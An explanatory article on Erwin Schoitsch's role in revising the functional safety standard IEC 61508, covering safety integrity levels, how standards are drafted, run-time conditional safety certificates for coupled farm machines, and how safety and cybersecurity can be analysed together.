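# Erwin Schoitsch and functional safety standards: IEC 61508 and its revisions

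## What is IEC 61508, and what part has Schoitsch played in it?

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable electronic systems. The committee uses "programmable electronic" to mean anything with a computer in it. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes worldwide standards for electrical technology, published the first edition in 1998 and the second in 2010. The final ballot on a third closed in November 2026. Engineers apply the standard to equipment such as emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants, burner controls, and the interlocks that stop a machine when someone opens its guard. Erwin Schoitsch, of the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology, has lectured on the standard since 2000 and has worked in the expert groups that revise it.

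### Functional safety and the safety lifecycle

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. For example, a level sensor, a controller and a valve can together stop the flow into a fuel tank, but they protect people only if all three work when the level gets too high. Closing the valve is a safety function, an action a system must perform to keep a particular risk tolerable. A wall around the tank is not an example of functional safety because it contains a spill without anything having to act. IEC 61508 does not cover hazards from the equipment itself, such as an electric shock from the controller's housing.

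IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft for vote of the third edition's Part 1, has a safety lifecycle of sixteen phases, which starts long before anyone chooses a sensor. For the tank, the engineers first describe the plant and set the limits of their study. They then analyse the hazards by asking what could make the tank overflow, how often, and who would be standing there. From this they derive overall safety requirements and allocate some to the electronic system and others to measures such as a mechanical float valve. They also plan operation, validation and installation at this point, while changes are still cheap.

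The next phases are the detailed specification of the electronic system, its construction, its installation, and validation of the finished system against the requirements. Operation and maintenance follow, lasting decades in many plants, and decommissioning comes last. A modification sends the team back to whichever earlier phase it affects. Engineers verify the results as they go, and assessors judge the work as a whole. The second edition set minimum levels of independence for these assessors, and the draft of the third also sets them for verification, validation and audits.

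### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades the dependability of a safety function in four safety integrity levels (SILs), with 4 the strictest. Each level covers a range of values on one of two measures, depending on how often the function has to act. The second edition defines a function that has to act no more than once a year as "low demand", and measures it by the average probability that it fails dangerously when a demand comes. A function that acts more often or continuously, such as one that holds a motor below a dangerous speed, is measured by the frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

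| SIL | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Suppose the tank's ordinary controls let the level rise too far once in 10 years, and every such event would cause an accident if nothing intervened. The operator can tolerate one accident in 5,000 years. The accident rate is the demand rate multiplied by p, the probability that the safety function fails on demand. So 1/5,000 = 1/10 × p, which gives p = 0.002. That lies between 0.001 and 0.01, so the function needs SIL 2.

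The result is sensitive to its inputs. If the controls misbehave every year, p drops to 0.0002 and the requirement becomes SIL 3. If a float valve, independent of the electronics, would stop nine overflows out of ten, p rises to 0.02 and SIL 1 is enough. A SIL therefore applies to a function in its setting, and a valve or controller alone does not have one in this sense. The tolerable rate of one in 5,000 years does not come from the standard either. IEC prescribes no level for any application and leaves that judgement to people who know the sector.

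For a single safety-related system, the lowest target in the bands is 0.00001 per demand, or 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, which is about one dangerous failure in 114,000 years of running. IEC accepts no lower target because, in its view, these limits represent what relatively complex systems can achieve at present, though it allows that simple designs may do better.

### Random and systematic failures

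Engineers can calculate such a number for hardware that wears out. If a valve sticks unnoticed once in 250 years on average, and a crew tests it every year, it has a chance of about 1 in 250 of sticking in any given year. When it does, it stays stuck for half a year on average before the next test. The probability of finding it stuck at a random moment is therefore about 1/250 × 1/2, or 0.002. That equals the whole allowance in the example, which must also cover the sensor and the controller. The designer can test more often, buy a better valve or fit a second one.

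A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or use. If an engineer calibrates the level sensor for water and the tank holds a lighter liquid, the reading will be wrong every time, and a second sensor with the same calibration will be wrong too. All software failures are systematic, since programs do not wear out. A faulty program fails whenever the triggering conditions recur, and nobody knows beforehand how often they will.

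IEC concedes that in general nobody can quantify the probability of systematic failures. It therefore prescribes methods of specifying, designing, testing and managing, which become more demanding as the level rises. Developers who meet all the requirements may then claim that the function reaches its target figure. For the tank's software, "0.002 per demand" is thus a claim based on how people did the work, backed by industrial experience and judgement, and no one has measured it. Accepting the figure on this basis is a reasonable convention, and the software part of the standard depends on it.

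### Seven parts, and the standards that follow them

Part 1 contains the general requirements and the lifecycle. Part 2 covers hardware and the electronic system as a whole, Part 3 covers software, and Part 4 contains definitions. The other three parts are guidance. Part 5 shows methods for determining a SIL, Part 6 explains how to apply Parts 2 and 3, and Part 7 is a catalogue of techniques.

Few of the people IEC 61508 affects read it directly. Its first stated aim is to help other committees write standards for their own sectors, and its second is to serve developers where no sector standard exists. IEC 61511 is the sector standard for the process industry, and ISO 26262 is the one for road vehicles. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2021), known as IEC 62061, covers machines, and its text places it within the framework of IEC 61508 as a sector standard. It does not cover the design of complex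 programmable subsystems, so the maker of a safety controller still has to use IEC 61508. A change of wording in IEC 61508 can therefore affect factories and vehicles years later, through the standards that other committees write.

IEC itself certifies nothing. It issues its standards as recommendations for international use, and independent bodies test and certify products against them.

### Schoitsch's documented roles

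The earliest dated records of Schoitsch's work on the standard are talks. He gave an overview of it at the ifabo event in mid-April 2000, the year in which the last parts of the first edition appeared (Schoitsch, 2000, *Überblick über IEC 6 1508, den Standard für Funktionale Sicherheit*). In June 2001 he presented its main points at a workshop of EWICS TC7, a European circle of specialists in safety-critical computing (Schoitsch, 2001, *The Key Messages of the Standard on Functional Safety*). On 4 May 2010, four days after the second edition came out, he presented it together with the draft of ISO 26262 at a standardisation workshop (Schoitsch, 2010, *ProSE Promotion, First results*). The AIT's database lists all three as talks. They are good evidence that he explained the standard to others early on, but they don't show that he wrote any of it.

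Evidence of his committee work appears later. In October 2016 he and a colleague reported on half a dozen IEC groups in slides for a workshop in Madrid. The slides, *Ongoing Standardization Work* (Schoitsch and Schmittner, 2016), contain the phrase "our intention" more than once in reference to a document. On 21 December 2018 he was an invited speaker at a meeting of IEC TC 65 WG 20, the working group on coordinating safety and security. The talk was titled *Safety & Security Industrial Viewpoint (ÖVE MR65 AG1)* (Schoitsch and Schober, 2018). MR65 AG1 is a group of the OVE, the association that runs Austria's national committee. The database entry lists Ernst Schober as the author and Schoitsch as the speaker, which links Schoitsch to the group's position on that day but doesn't show that he held an office in the group.

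The best source on the maintenance team is Schoitsch's own talk, *Cybersecurity und Safety in Smart Manufacturing* (Schoitsch, 2022), given at an OVE conference on 6 October 2022. He listed the groups in which most of the work behind his slides took place, including the IEC 61508 maintenance team of IEC SC 65A, the subcommittee responsible for the standard, and working group 3 of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint committee on artificial intelligence. That working group and the software maintenance team together wrote what became ISO/IEC TR 5469. Despite its name, the software team maintains four of the seven parts of IEC 61508, according to *Maintenance of IEC 61508-3, -4, -6 and -7*, a page of the German national committee, DKE. Schoitsch appears in these documents as an expert, a speaker and a reporter on work in progress, but not as the convenor or editor of any part of IEC 61508. He warned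 his 2022 audience that most of the figures came from unfinished drafts and that the selection was his personal view.

### How a revision proceeds

An expert's influence on a standard depends a good deal on the rules. In *Deliverable Report on Ethics and Environmental Requirements*, Schoitsch (2022) explained these rules to his partners in AI4CSM, a European research project on connected cars. National committees nominate experts, comment on drafts and vote. The experts write the text, and only they see the working documents, so an outsider can rarely tell who proposed a given sentence.

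A new project starts with a proposal, which the national committees vote on. It also needs a minimum number of countries, five in his example, that will send experts. Those experts write a working draft in the preparatory stage, when a member can influence the text most directly. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so changing one to the other changes what a manufacturer must prove.

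The committee draft (CD) then goes to the national committees for comment. The group must discuss and resolve every comment, and it may need several committee drafts to reach agreement. Schoitsch recalls more than 500 pages of comments on some documents. The draft for vote, which the IEC calls a CDV and ISO a DIS, follows with a twelve-week ballot. Schoitsch calls the final draft (FDIS) "de facto THE Standard". Countries vote on it but can submit only editorial corrections. About five years after publication, a review determines whether to confirm, revise or withdraw the standard. A published standard such as IEC 61508 re-enters the process through that review, and the maintenance team does the drafting.

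Each country has one vote, "China or Luxembourg", whatever its size and however many experts it sends. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the rulebook of both organisations, a draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Most questions are settled without a formal vote. Convenors have to look for consensus first, which does not require unanimity but gives a persistent minority some weight. This arrangement favours a small country such as Austria, but it takes time. Schoitsch says his longest experience was with IEC 61508, "de facto more than ten years", with a long preliminary study before official development could begin. Research projects run for about three years, so he concludes that their partners have to stay committed after the funding ends.

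### One nomination, and one failed project

In the 2022 conference talk, Schoitsch says his nomination as an expert allowed work to start on IEC 63278-3, which was to specify security provisions for asset administration shells. An asset administration shell is a standardised digital description of an industrial asset, such as a pump or a robot, that software from different companies can read. The rules required five countries to take part, and his nomination added a fifth to the four that were ready.

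This is his own account, and it fits the five-country rule in his AI4CSM report. The nomination only ensured that there would be a project. The whole group, and later the national votes, determined its content. A larger country could have filled the place just as well. Still, when only a handful of countries care about a subject, one willing person backed by a national committee can determine whether a standard gets written.

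IEC TS 62879 was planned as a specification on human factors and functional safety, a subject on which IEC 61508 had general requirements but no detailed guidance. Schoitsch and Schmittner explained the motive in their Madrid slides, saying that human factors lay behind more than 90% of the incidents in British airspace in 1997. An ad hoc group surveyed the question and reported in September 2012 to subcommittee SC 65A, which set up a working group. Drafting began in 2013. The specification was to cover the whole lifecycle, with a normative part on process and an informative part with guidance, in a format that a later edition of IEC 61508 could easily absorb. The convenor left in 2014 and the schedule slipped. A new convenor from Germany restarted the work in October 2016, two days before the Madrid workshop.

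By December 2022 Schoitsch was using IEC 62879 as his example of a project deleted at the preparatory stage, noting that it had provided input to other standards. That October, Peter Ladkin, a German safety specialist who worked on the third edition of IEC 61508, had written on a mailing list that the separate standard "fell through" (Ladkin 2022, *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*). Neither man gives the cause. The project had lost two years after one person left, which suggests that such work depends heavily on a few volunteers. Ladkin thought that a revival would have to wait until key people had more time.

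Edition 3 does much less on human factors than the working group had planned. Ladkin contributed heavily to what he calls a slightly more detailed formulation in Part 1, which mainly refers readers to the existing literature. The introduction to the 2025 draft requires a safety strategy to consider the influence of humans, and its scope states that a person can form part of a safety-related system. But IEC adds that the document does not consider human factors in the design of such systems in detail. IEC's catalogue entry for the final draft of Part 1 (2026) limits the related requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and refers readers to outside guidance for the rest. The entry also lists more detailed requirements on the competence of people, which are not in the 2025 draft's list of changes. For the tank, the analysts have to ask whether an operator might silence the alarm, but they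 must look elsewhere for how to design a control room in which that is unlikely.

### From the first edition to the third

IEC (1998) published the software part of the first edition on 15 December 1998 and withdrew it on 30 April 2010, the day IEC (2010) issued its replacement. The first revision therefore took more than eleven years between publications, and the second has already taken more than sixteen.

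The committee draft of Edition 3 was circulated at the start of October 2022, and Ladkin told his list that comments were open until January 2023. The next stage was the draft for vote. Part 1 was open from 14 February to 9 May 2025, which matches the twelve weeks Schoitsch describes, and Part 3 followed a week later. IEC's project record for Part 3 gives 1 June 2026 as the date the final text arrives for formal approval.

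The final ballot on all seven parts closed on 13 November 2026. In mid-November, IEC's catalogue still listed Part 7 as "in development", although the entry already used the designation IEC 61508-7:2026. There was no sign of publication by early December, so the 2010 edition remains in force.

The schedule published by the 61508 Association, a British industry body that nominates experts to the national committee's mirror group, is out of date. Its *Standards Development* page still lists the draft for vote as due in early 2026, a year after the vote opened. The page's forecast of early 2027 for the finished edition may still be right.

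## How did he want software, and systems that change in use, to be assessed?

Since nobody can calculate a failure rate for software, Part 3 of IEC 61508 requires developers to follow a controlled lifecycle and choose their methods from tables graded by SIL. The lifecycle runs from a specification of the safety requirements through architecture, design and coding to tests of single modules, the combined software, and the software on its hardware. Validation follows, and later modifications have their own procedure. The result should be "systematic capability", which Ladkin (2019), in *Cybersecurity for safety in IEC 61508-3*, describes as what makes software fit for use in a safety function.

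The tables in Edition 2 mark each technique, at each SIL, as highly recommended, recommended, no recommendation, or not recommended. For instance, IEC recommends model-based testing at SIL 1 and 2 and highly recommends it at SIL 3 and 4. Developers who go against a "highly recommended" or a "not recommended" have to justify the choice and get the assessor's agreement.

Dynamic reconfiguration has no recommendation at SIL 1 and is "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4, though this does not ban it. IEC's catalogue of techniques uses the term for software that moves its functions onto the remaining hardware after a fault, which is narrower than machines from different makers connecting in a field. The entry still fits the general approach of Part 3, in which people analyse and test one arrangement and then keep it.

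### The proposals of March 2015

Schoitsch wanted the third edition to cover more than that. On 17 and 18 March 2015 he was an invited speaker at a meeting in Toulouse to prepare the new Part 3. The AIT's entry for the talk, Schoitsch (2015), in *Proposals for IEC 61508-3 ED 3.0 Updates and Extensions*, is little more than a title listing six subjects: cybersecurity, contract-based design, combined analysis and test, model-based testing with a tool called MoMuT, the safety case, and run-time certification. What he meant by them has to be inferred from the research projects he was working in.

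He had reason to come early, because he thought research results could enter a standard only when a project and a revision happened to coincide. He described this "window of opportunity" weeks later in Schoitsch (2015), *Standardization survey and initial standardization report*, written for the European project EMC². By his account, the AIT had already got model-based testing and automated test generation into Edition 2 because the third year of its project MOGENTES fell in the last stage of that revision.

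This time the chance to revise the standard was further off than the AIT's name for the event, "kick-off meeting", suggests. According to *IEC TR 63069*, a 2019 message on the mailing list where Ladkin writes, IEC had still not formally declared a revision. The convenors had asked the 31 participating countries for suggestions in early 2017 and received almost 300, which the maintenance teams would have to address. A proposal from 2015 therefore needed a national committee to resubmit it.

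In contract-based design, a component's contract states what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees when those assumptions hold. Without a contract, an engineer who reuses a component in a new system has to argue its safety afresh. SafeCer, a project on certifying reusable components, had worked on this, and Schoitsch lists it among the projects whose experience EMC² could draw on.

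The theory has an exact rule for replacing a part. Write a contract as an assumption *a* and a guarantee *g*. According to *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), contract 1 refines contract 2 if

a₂ ≤ a₁ and (a₁ → g₁) ≤ (a₂ → g₂),

where ≤ can be read as "implies". The new part must work wherever the old one had to, and must do at least as much there. Suppose a valve for the fuel tank assumes a supply of 22 to 26 volts and guarantees to close within two seconds. A valve that closes in 1.5 seconds on 20 to 28 volts can replace it. One that closes in a single second but needs at least 24 volts cannot.

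Analysis examines a model or program without running it. It can cover all inputs at once, but its results hold only as far as the model is correct. Tests run the real system on a few inputs. Edition 2 rates the two kinds of technique separately and does not cover how much testing a successful analysis can replace, or where to direct the tests when an analysis is doubtful. The MBAT project (Combined Model-based Analysis and Testing of Embedded Systems) worked on this subject.

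The AIT and Graz University of Technology developed **MoMuT** from work in MOGENTES. The tool takes a model of the required behaviour and makes many copies, each with one small fault. In the tank's model, "close the valve above 90%" might become "above 95%". The tool then searches for inputs that make a faulty copy respond differently from the original, and uses them as a test. This method shows which mistakes the tests would catch, while ordinary coverage figures show which code the tests ran. It can't catch a mistake in the model itself.

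**The safety case.** IEC 61508 already requires developers to produce many documents, which assessors then judge. A safety case adds the argument that connects these documents, linking the claim that the system is safe enough to each piece of evidence. The poster EMC²'s *WP6* presents the AIT's tool for this, WEFACT, which traces claims to requirements and requirements to evidence. Schoitsch also pointed to IEC 62741, a 2015 guide to the "dependability case", which covers reliability and maintainability too. Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, gives the best reason for using a safety case for systems that change in use. He argues that certification by standard works in conservative fields, where committees can build on experience, but is likely to work less well where innovation moves ahead of that experience.

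### Certificates with conditions

Run-time certification was the most ambitious of the five. In a 2015 article, Amorim, Schneider, Schoitsch and colleagues objected that all the relevant safety standards assume that the context of use is completely known during development. Some systems form only when their parts connect. In his EMC² report, Schoitsch wrote that certification did not consider such adaptive systems, and that they needed new or extended standards as well as new techniques.

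Schoitsch took the idea to the standards committees, but it came from others. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015), a survey, credits the term to John Rushby, who in 2008 proposed doing part of the certification while the system runs. Schneider and Trapp developed the version that EMC² used, the conditional safety certificate or "ConSert", at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute.

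A ConSert lists guarantees that a machine can give. Each guarantee depends on demands that other machines have to meet and on run-time evidence that the machine collects itself, for instance from a sensor. These conditions are combined with "and" and "or". According to *WAP* (2021), safety experts or authorised bodies should issue a ConSert only after a stringent manual check of the safety argument, as they would an ordinary certificate. People therefore still certify the cases in advance, and the machines only determine which approved case applies.

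### The tractor and the baler

Schoitsch and Schmittner's Madrid slides used the EMC² example, which comes from Fraunhofer IESE. A farmer couples a round baler from one maker to a tractor from another. The baler, which presses hay into bales, can take control of the tractor's speed, steering and hydraulic valves. Neither maker has examined this pair. With 50 tractor models and 40 baler models on the market, there would be only 90 machines to certify but 2,000 pairs to examine.

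The baler's makers begin with the hazards. The tractor's hydraulics move the rear gate through which the finished bale leaves, and the slides list two ways in which this can go wrong:

| Fault | Possible causes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No hydraulic flow when the baler needs it | Failed communication, sensor, or control unit in either machine | The gate does not open or close when it must |
| Hydraulic flow when nobody wants it | Failed sensor, control unit or operator's terminal, or a false request from another device | The gate opens or closes when it must not |

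The second is the more obvious danger to someone standing behind the baler. Each also limits what can be done about the other, because a design that cuts the flow at the slightest doubt will leave the gate stuck more often.

Next the makers sort the causes. They can guard against a failure of the baler's own sensor or control unit themselves. The tractor's valve and the terminal are beyond their reach, so these become demands. In simplified form, the ConSert might state that the baler guarantees safe automatic unloading if

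- the tractor guarantees no hydraulic flow without a valid request,
- the tractor guarantees flow within a set time after a valid request,
- the terminal guarantees that it sends no false requests, and
- the baler's own evidence shows that the tractor has stopped.

Each guarantee also has a required level of integrity. A second, weaker guarantee has no demands and allows only unloading by hand.

An independent body checks the argument before the machines go on sale. When the farmer couples them, the software first checks whether their certificates are compatible. Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, a handbook on the method, calls this stage "composition time". A guarantee matches a demand only if both concern the same type of service and the guaranteed values cover the required ones. The check starts with the machines that depend on no others, here the tractor and the terminal, and ends with the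 baler. If the tractor's certificate includes no guarantee about unrequested flow, automatic unloading stays off and the driver operates the gate.

If everything matches, "evaluation time" begins and lasts until the work ends. Each machine keeps collecting evidence and signalling to the others which guarantees it can currently give. If the baler loses the signal that the tractor has stopped, it withdraws its guarantee and the automatic function ends.

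### Updates

Schoitsch saw a further use for these certificates. His slides describe a basic conflict between safety, where the rule is "never change if possible", and security, where it is "frequent updates". Both rules are sound, because every modification of a safety system means rework and may introduce a new mistake, while attackers keep finding weaknesses. Amorim and colleagues point out that a system may need a security update the day after it goes into production.

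He wanted such systems to be certified incrementally. If an updated component still fulfils its contract, the rest of the system can keep its certificates, and the machines repeat only the check between them. This would save much work, but somebody must first show that the new version fulfils the contract. The run-time check compares certificates and does not examine the code, so a tractor with a faulty update and an unchanged certificate would pass. He also mentioned an alternative in which several virtual machines rotate through active, stand-by and cleansing states, so that one can be cleaned while another works.

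Researchers still had the same hope ten years after the Madrid slides. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, proposes a framework with explicit contracts that would let engineers who replace a subsystem renew only the affected evidence.

### Three objections

A ConSert can contain only conditions that somebody foresaw. If a partner is unknown, its certificate won't match and the function stays off. An unforeseen interaction is more dangerous because every certificate could still match. For example, a front loader and a baler might each draw oil within their agreed limits but together exhaust the pump, so that the gate stops halfway. The developers of ConSerts accept that safe parts do not automatically make a safe whole. They let a certificate require evidence about the combination, such as proof that two supposedly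 independent services share no component, and they recommend the method mainly for industries with common rules and known forms of cooperation, such as farming. That is a fair reply, though it gives up some of the openness that made the idea attractive. Moving more of the analysis to run time would restore that openness, but EMC²'s *WP6 System Qualification and Certification* warns that flexibility and complexity rise together.

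The monitor itself must also be trustworthy, since an error in it could switch on a dangerous function. Fraunhofer IESE keeps it small enough for a person to review. A tool generates it from the certificate, with about 150 lines of fixed code and 10 more for each element, so a certificate with 20 elements gives about 350 lines. According to the handbook, nobody could yet validate the next step, compiling this code into a running program, but a verified compiler might solve the problem. The monitor also takes a majority vote over recent readings, so a single false reading has no effect. With a window of three, a real change takes effect only at the second reading, and the designer has to allow for that delay.

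When no company has put the whole system together, it also has to be settled who is responsible for the result. In the baler example, the manufacturers' convention is that the maker of the controlling application, here the baler, is responsible for the combination. Schoitsch looked to a more general standard, IEC 62853 on the dependability of open systems, which was then still a draft. According to his summary in *Upcoming Standards for Open Adaptive CPS, IoT and Cloud-based Systems* (Schoitsch, 2017), organisations need processes for accommodating change, achieving accountability, responding to failures and building consensus, with a dependability case to support them. These processes establish beforehand who is accountable, but they don't identify which machine failed. Contracts may help with that. The 2025 work on diagnosing faults uses them to trace a failure of the whole system to a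 component. *Model-Driven Data Contracts for Digital Twin Services* (2026) extends them to the quality of the data that components exchange, with monitors generated from the same description.

The farm machinery industry has meanwhile adopted something simpler. In January 2020 the manufacturer Krone announced the first certified round balers that control a tractor (*Round baler controls tractor*, 2020). When the chamber is full, the baler stops the tractor, wraps the bale, opens the rear door and unloads. Makers put each machine through a conformance test run by AEF, the industry's electronics foundation. According to Future Farming's *Growing number of brands get AEF TIM certification*, the machines share an electronic key when they first connect and check it each time they are coupled again. The scheme thus has separate certification and an automatic check in the field, as Schoitsch wanted,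 but the description includes no conditional guarantees that change during work. The industry may not need them for two machines with a well-known interface.

### What reached the drafts of Part 3

At a meeting in Tokyo in April 2016, the group preparing Part 3 received an extensive proposal based on EMC² work. *Intermediate Standardization Report* (Schoitsch, El Salloum and Armengaud, 2016) lists only security changes from that proposal, a discouraging first sign for run-time certification. Schoitsch's slides from October 2016 and January 2017 described the "positioning" of run-time certification in Edition 3 as ongoing.

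In the February 2025 draft for vote, Part 3 of IEC 61508 has no clause or annex on contracts, safety cases or run-time certification. Its headings follow the familiar lifecycle. Individual techniques are listed in the tables of Annexes A and B, so there could be new entries for contracts or for combining analysis with tests that the headings do not show. Model-based testing needed no new entry because it had been in the tables since 2010. Run-time certification would need far more than a table entry, because it changes when the assessment happens and who completes it. The closest heading is Annex G, on systems configured by application data. Its guidance ranges from fixed functions that engineers only configure to open ones that they program, which is different from machines connecting to each other in the field.

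The draft has a new normative annex on confidence in software tools, with sections on planning, classification and user documentation. Schoitsch's 2017 slides covered the existing rules, which distinguish between text editors, test generators (which may miss a fault) and code generators (which may create one). In the slides, he complained that functional safety standards didn't deal sufficiently with chains of tools. The annex goes in the direction he wanted, though nothing connects it to him, and its visible headings are about using a tool, with no mention of chains.

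IEC (2024) also published a technical specification separate from Part 3, IEC TS 61508-3-2, on mathematical and logical techniques for establishing exact properties of software. It gives guidance to developers who want to prove that a component fulfils its contract, but they must carry out the proof before the machine leaves the factory.

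## Should a safety standard cover cybersecurity?

A proof that software fulfils its specification is of little use if someone can change the software afterwards. IEC 61508 was originally developed to address failures caused by worn-out parts and honest mistakes, whereas an attacker deliberately chooses when to strike and looks for inputs that the tests missed.

Ladkin's chapter *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* distinguishes three ways an intruder can make a plant unsafe, and all of them apply to the fuel tank. The intruder can create a hazard directly, for instance by starting a pump. He can also make a known hazard more frequent. If he makes the tank's level rise too far once a year instead of once every 10 years, a safety function with p = 0.002 allows an accident every 500 years instead of every 5,000. Finally, he can block the safety function by falsifying the sensor's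 signal or altering the program. Then p is close to 1 whatever the SIL, and a second controller with the same weakness doesn't help.

Such an attack happened in 2017, when the Triton malware reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The chapter also lists weaknesses that Chatham House, a British policy institute, found in nuclear power plants. Operators charged their phones from USB ports in the control room, and staff left default passwords in place. In 1992 a maintenance contractor with an infected computer loaded malware into a control system through a private network connection. The connection's careful construction helped the malware get through.

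### What Edition 2 requires

The 2010 edition mentions security in only a handful of places, sometimes with a binding "shall" and sometimes with a mere "should".

| Place | Content | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1, 1.2 k) | The hazard and risk analysis has to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions | Statement of scope |
| Part 1, 1.2 m) | Security policies and security services are outside the standard | Exclusion |
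| Part 1, 7.4.2.3 | Determine the hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including malevolent or unauthorised action | Shall |
| Part 1, 7.4.2.3 | If a security threat is reasonably foreseeable, analyse the threats | Should |
| Part 1, 7.5.2.2 | If there are threats, analyse the vulnerabilities in order to specify security requirements | Should |
| Part 3, D.2.4 | Describe in the software's safety manual any security measures taken | Shall |

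Part 2, on hardware, does not address cybersecurity. For guidance, IEC refers readers to IEC 62443, the series on cybersecurity for industrial automation and control systems.

The tank's engineers therefore have to ask whether somebody might attack it, but IEC 61508 only recommends what they should do if an attack is possible. The rule that the safety manual must describe security measures doesn't require a developer to take any. According to the chapter, IEC 61508 does not require any specific action to improve security. The process industry's own standard, IEC 61511, has been stricter since 2016. It requires a security risk assessment and a design that can withstand the risks identified. The chapter still describes both standards as inadequate against the weaknesses found in the nuclear plants.

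### Schoitsch's "security-aware" safety

Schoitsch credited Edition 2 as the first functional safety standard to consider security, but he wanted much more. Cybersecurity came first among the six subjects of his March 2015 proposals for Part 3. He used the term "security-aware safety" to mean that the people responsible for safety should treat an attack as one more possible cause of a hazard, from the first analysis through to maintenance.

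In their Madrid slides, Schoitsch and Schmittner added that the subject "needs consideration in part 1 and 2 as well!!" They had good reason, because the hazard analysis is in Part 1, and the ports and network connections through which an attacker gets in fall largely under Part 2. These include USB sockets, which a programmer can't close by following Part 3.

Joint work also matters because security measures can do harm. A control panel that locks after three wrong passwords keeps intruders out, but it may also keep out an operator who mistypes during an emergency. The slides cite IEC 62859, a standard for nuclear plants, as a model. Under its principles, security must not interfere with the plant's safety objectives, and engineers must analyse how security features can fail and how that would affect safety functions. The two departments also need to work together to resolve the conflict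 between leaving a safe system alone and updating it often.

According to Schoitsch, the group preparing Part 3 decided around the time of the Toulouse meeting to provide more guidance, some of it mandatory, on a coordinated approach. The security changes the group received in Tokyo a year later followed from that decision. These were still a preparatory group's plans, and the national committees had not yet voted on anything.

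### Analysing failures and attacks together

Safety engineers have long used failure mode and effects analysis to examine how each component of a system can fail, what would follow and how likely it is. The AIT's version, FMVEA (Failure Modes, Vulnerabilities and Effects Analysis), adds the ways someone could attack each component. For the tank's level sensor, "reads too low because of wrong calibration" is a failure mode and "reads too low because someone alters the signal" is a threat mode. The effect is an overflow in both cases, so the analysts assess it once. They then derive safety and security requirements from the same table, and can see whether a measure against one problem helps with the other or makes it worse.

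The likelihood of an attack is harder to estimate, because an attacker has no failure rate as a sensor does. The AIT instead uses four factors, whose initials spell CARE, to rate how easy an attack would be. The values come from work on vehicles.

| Factor | 3 (easiest) | 2 | 1 | 0 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities needed | Amateur | Mechanic, repair shop | Hacker, automotive expert | Team of experts from several fields |
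| Availability of information | Public | For maintenance, customers or operators | For the manufacturer or system integrator | Only inside the component's supplier |
| Reachability | Always, through untrusted networks | Through private networks, or at times through untrusted ones | At times through private networks, or by easy physical access | Only by physical access |
| Equipment needed | Ordinary IT devices | Specialised but on public sale | Tailor-made | Several tailor-made devices |

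A tank controller that is always on the internet and has its factory password in a public manual scores 3 on every factor. Taking it off the internet immediately lowers its reachability score in the table.

The scores are ranks, however, and a 2 does not mean twice the probability of a 1, so nobody can add them to the failure rate of a valve to find out whether the tank meets its target of 0.002. The four factors also leave out motive, so an attractive target and an unattractive one can score the same. And the scores go out of date. If someone publishes a supplier's secret documentation, the score for availability of information rises from 0 to 3, although nothing in the plant has changed. To deal with that last problem, Schmittner, Ma, Schoitsch and a fourth author wanted engineers to repeat the threat modelling in every phase of the lifecycle and promptly add newly discovered vulnerabilities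 to a shared catalogue (ERCIM News, *Autonomous Vehicles*, 2017).

### Cars and railways

The AIT had more visible success with ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles. Its first edition did not count attacks among the causes of hazards. The standard did cover foreseeable misuse, but this meant a reckless driver and not a hacker. In January 2015, two months before Toulouse, the AIT presented a proposal to the ISO group in Berlin with five points:

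- consider cybersecurity as a risk factor in the hazard and risk analysis;
- take appropriate security measures, with recommendations on which security standards fit;
- add a phase in which engineers resolve conflicts between safety and security requirements;
- take the security concept into account when validating the safety concept;
- consider security throughout the safety lifecycle.

Several countries supported the proposal, but others objected that the safety group had already decided to leave the subject alone because it lacked the knowledge. According to Schoitsch and Schmittner, the proposal led to a joint team on cybersecurity and safety. The draft of the second edition then gained one new mandatory requirement in Part 2, on management, with notes there and in Part 4, on development at system level. The team was also working on a guideline for the interface between the two disciplines.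 ERCIM News reported that the AIT belonged to the task group that wrote the resulting annex. The new text falls well short of the five points, and the claim that the proposal led to it comes from the proposers.

A related argument arose over a security standard for cars. German bodies proposed an independent standard that did not start from safety. SAE, the American engineering society, wanted a combined process for systems that affect safety and a stand-alone process for the rest. The Austrian committee supported SAE's approach. It accepted that security might need extra steps in maintenance and operation, but wanted the standard to generally follow the ISO 26262 lifecycle because "the primary goal are safe vehicles". The slides do not identify who drafted the committee's comment. The resulting standard, ISO/SAE 21434 of 2021, is a separate cybersecurity standard.

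The railway example suggests that safety and basic security overlap a good deal. The lowest of the four security levels in IEC 62443 is meant to protect against casual or accidental misuse and has 41 requirements. The railway safety standards EN 50129 and EN 50159 explicitly cover most of them, since safety systems have to withstand operators' errors and foreseeable misuse anyway. Railway systems usually meet some of the other requirements without an explicit rule, and a few requirements have nothing to do with safety. A German pre-standard added the missing ones to the safety requirements.

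This is encouraging for anyone who wants one set of requirements, but Schoitsch and Schmittner left levels 2 to 4, which cover deliberate attackers, as an open question. We can infer little about protection against a skilled team from protection against a clumsy employee.

### The general document and its scope

Schoitsch also hoped for a document that would apply across sectors. In October 2014 an ad hoc group of IEC TC 65, the committee for industrial automation, began to study how to coordinate safety and security standards. The group said it intended to recommend better use of existing standards, not to write new ones. The committee then set up working group 20 to write a technical specification, IEC TS 63069.

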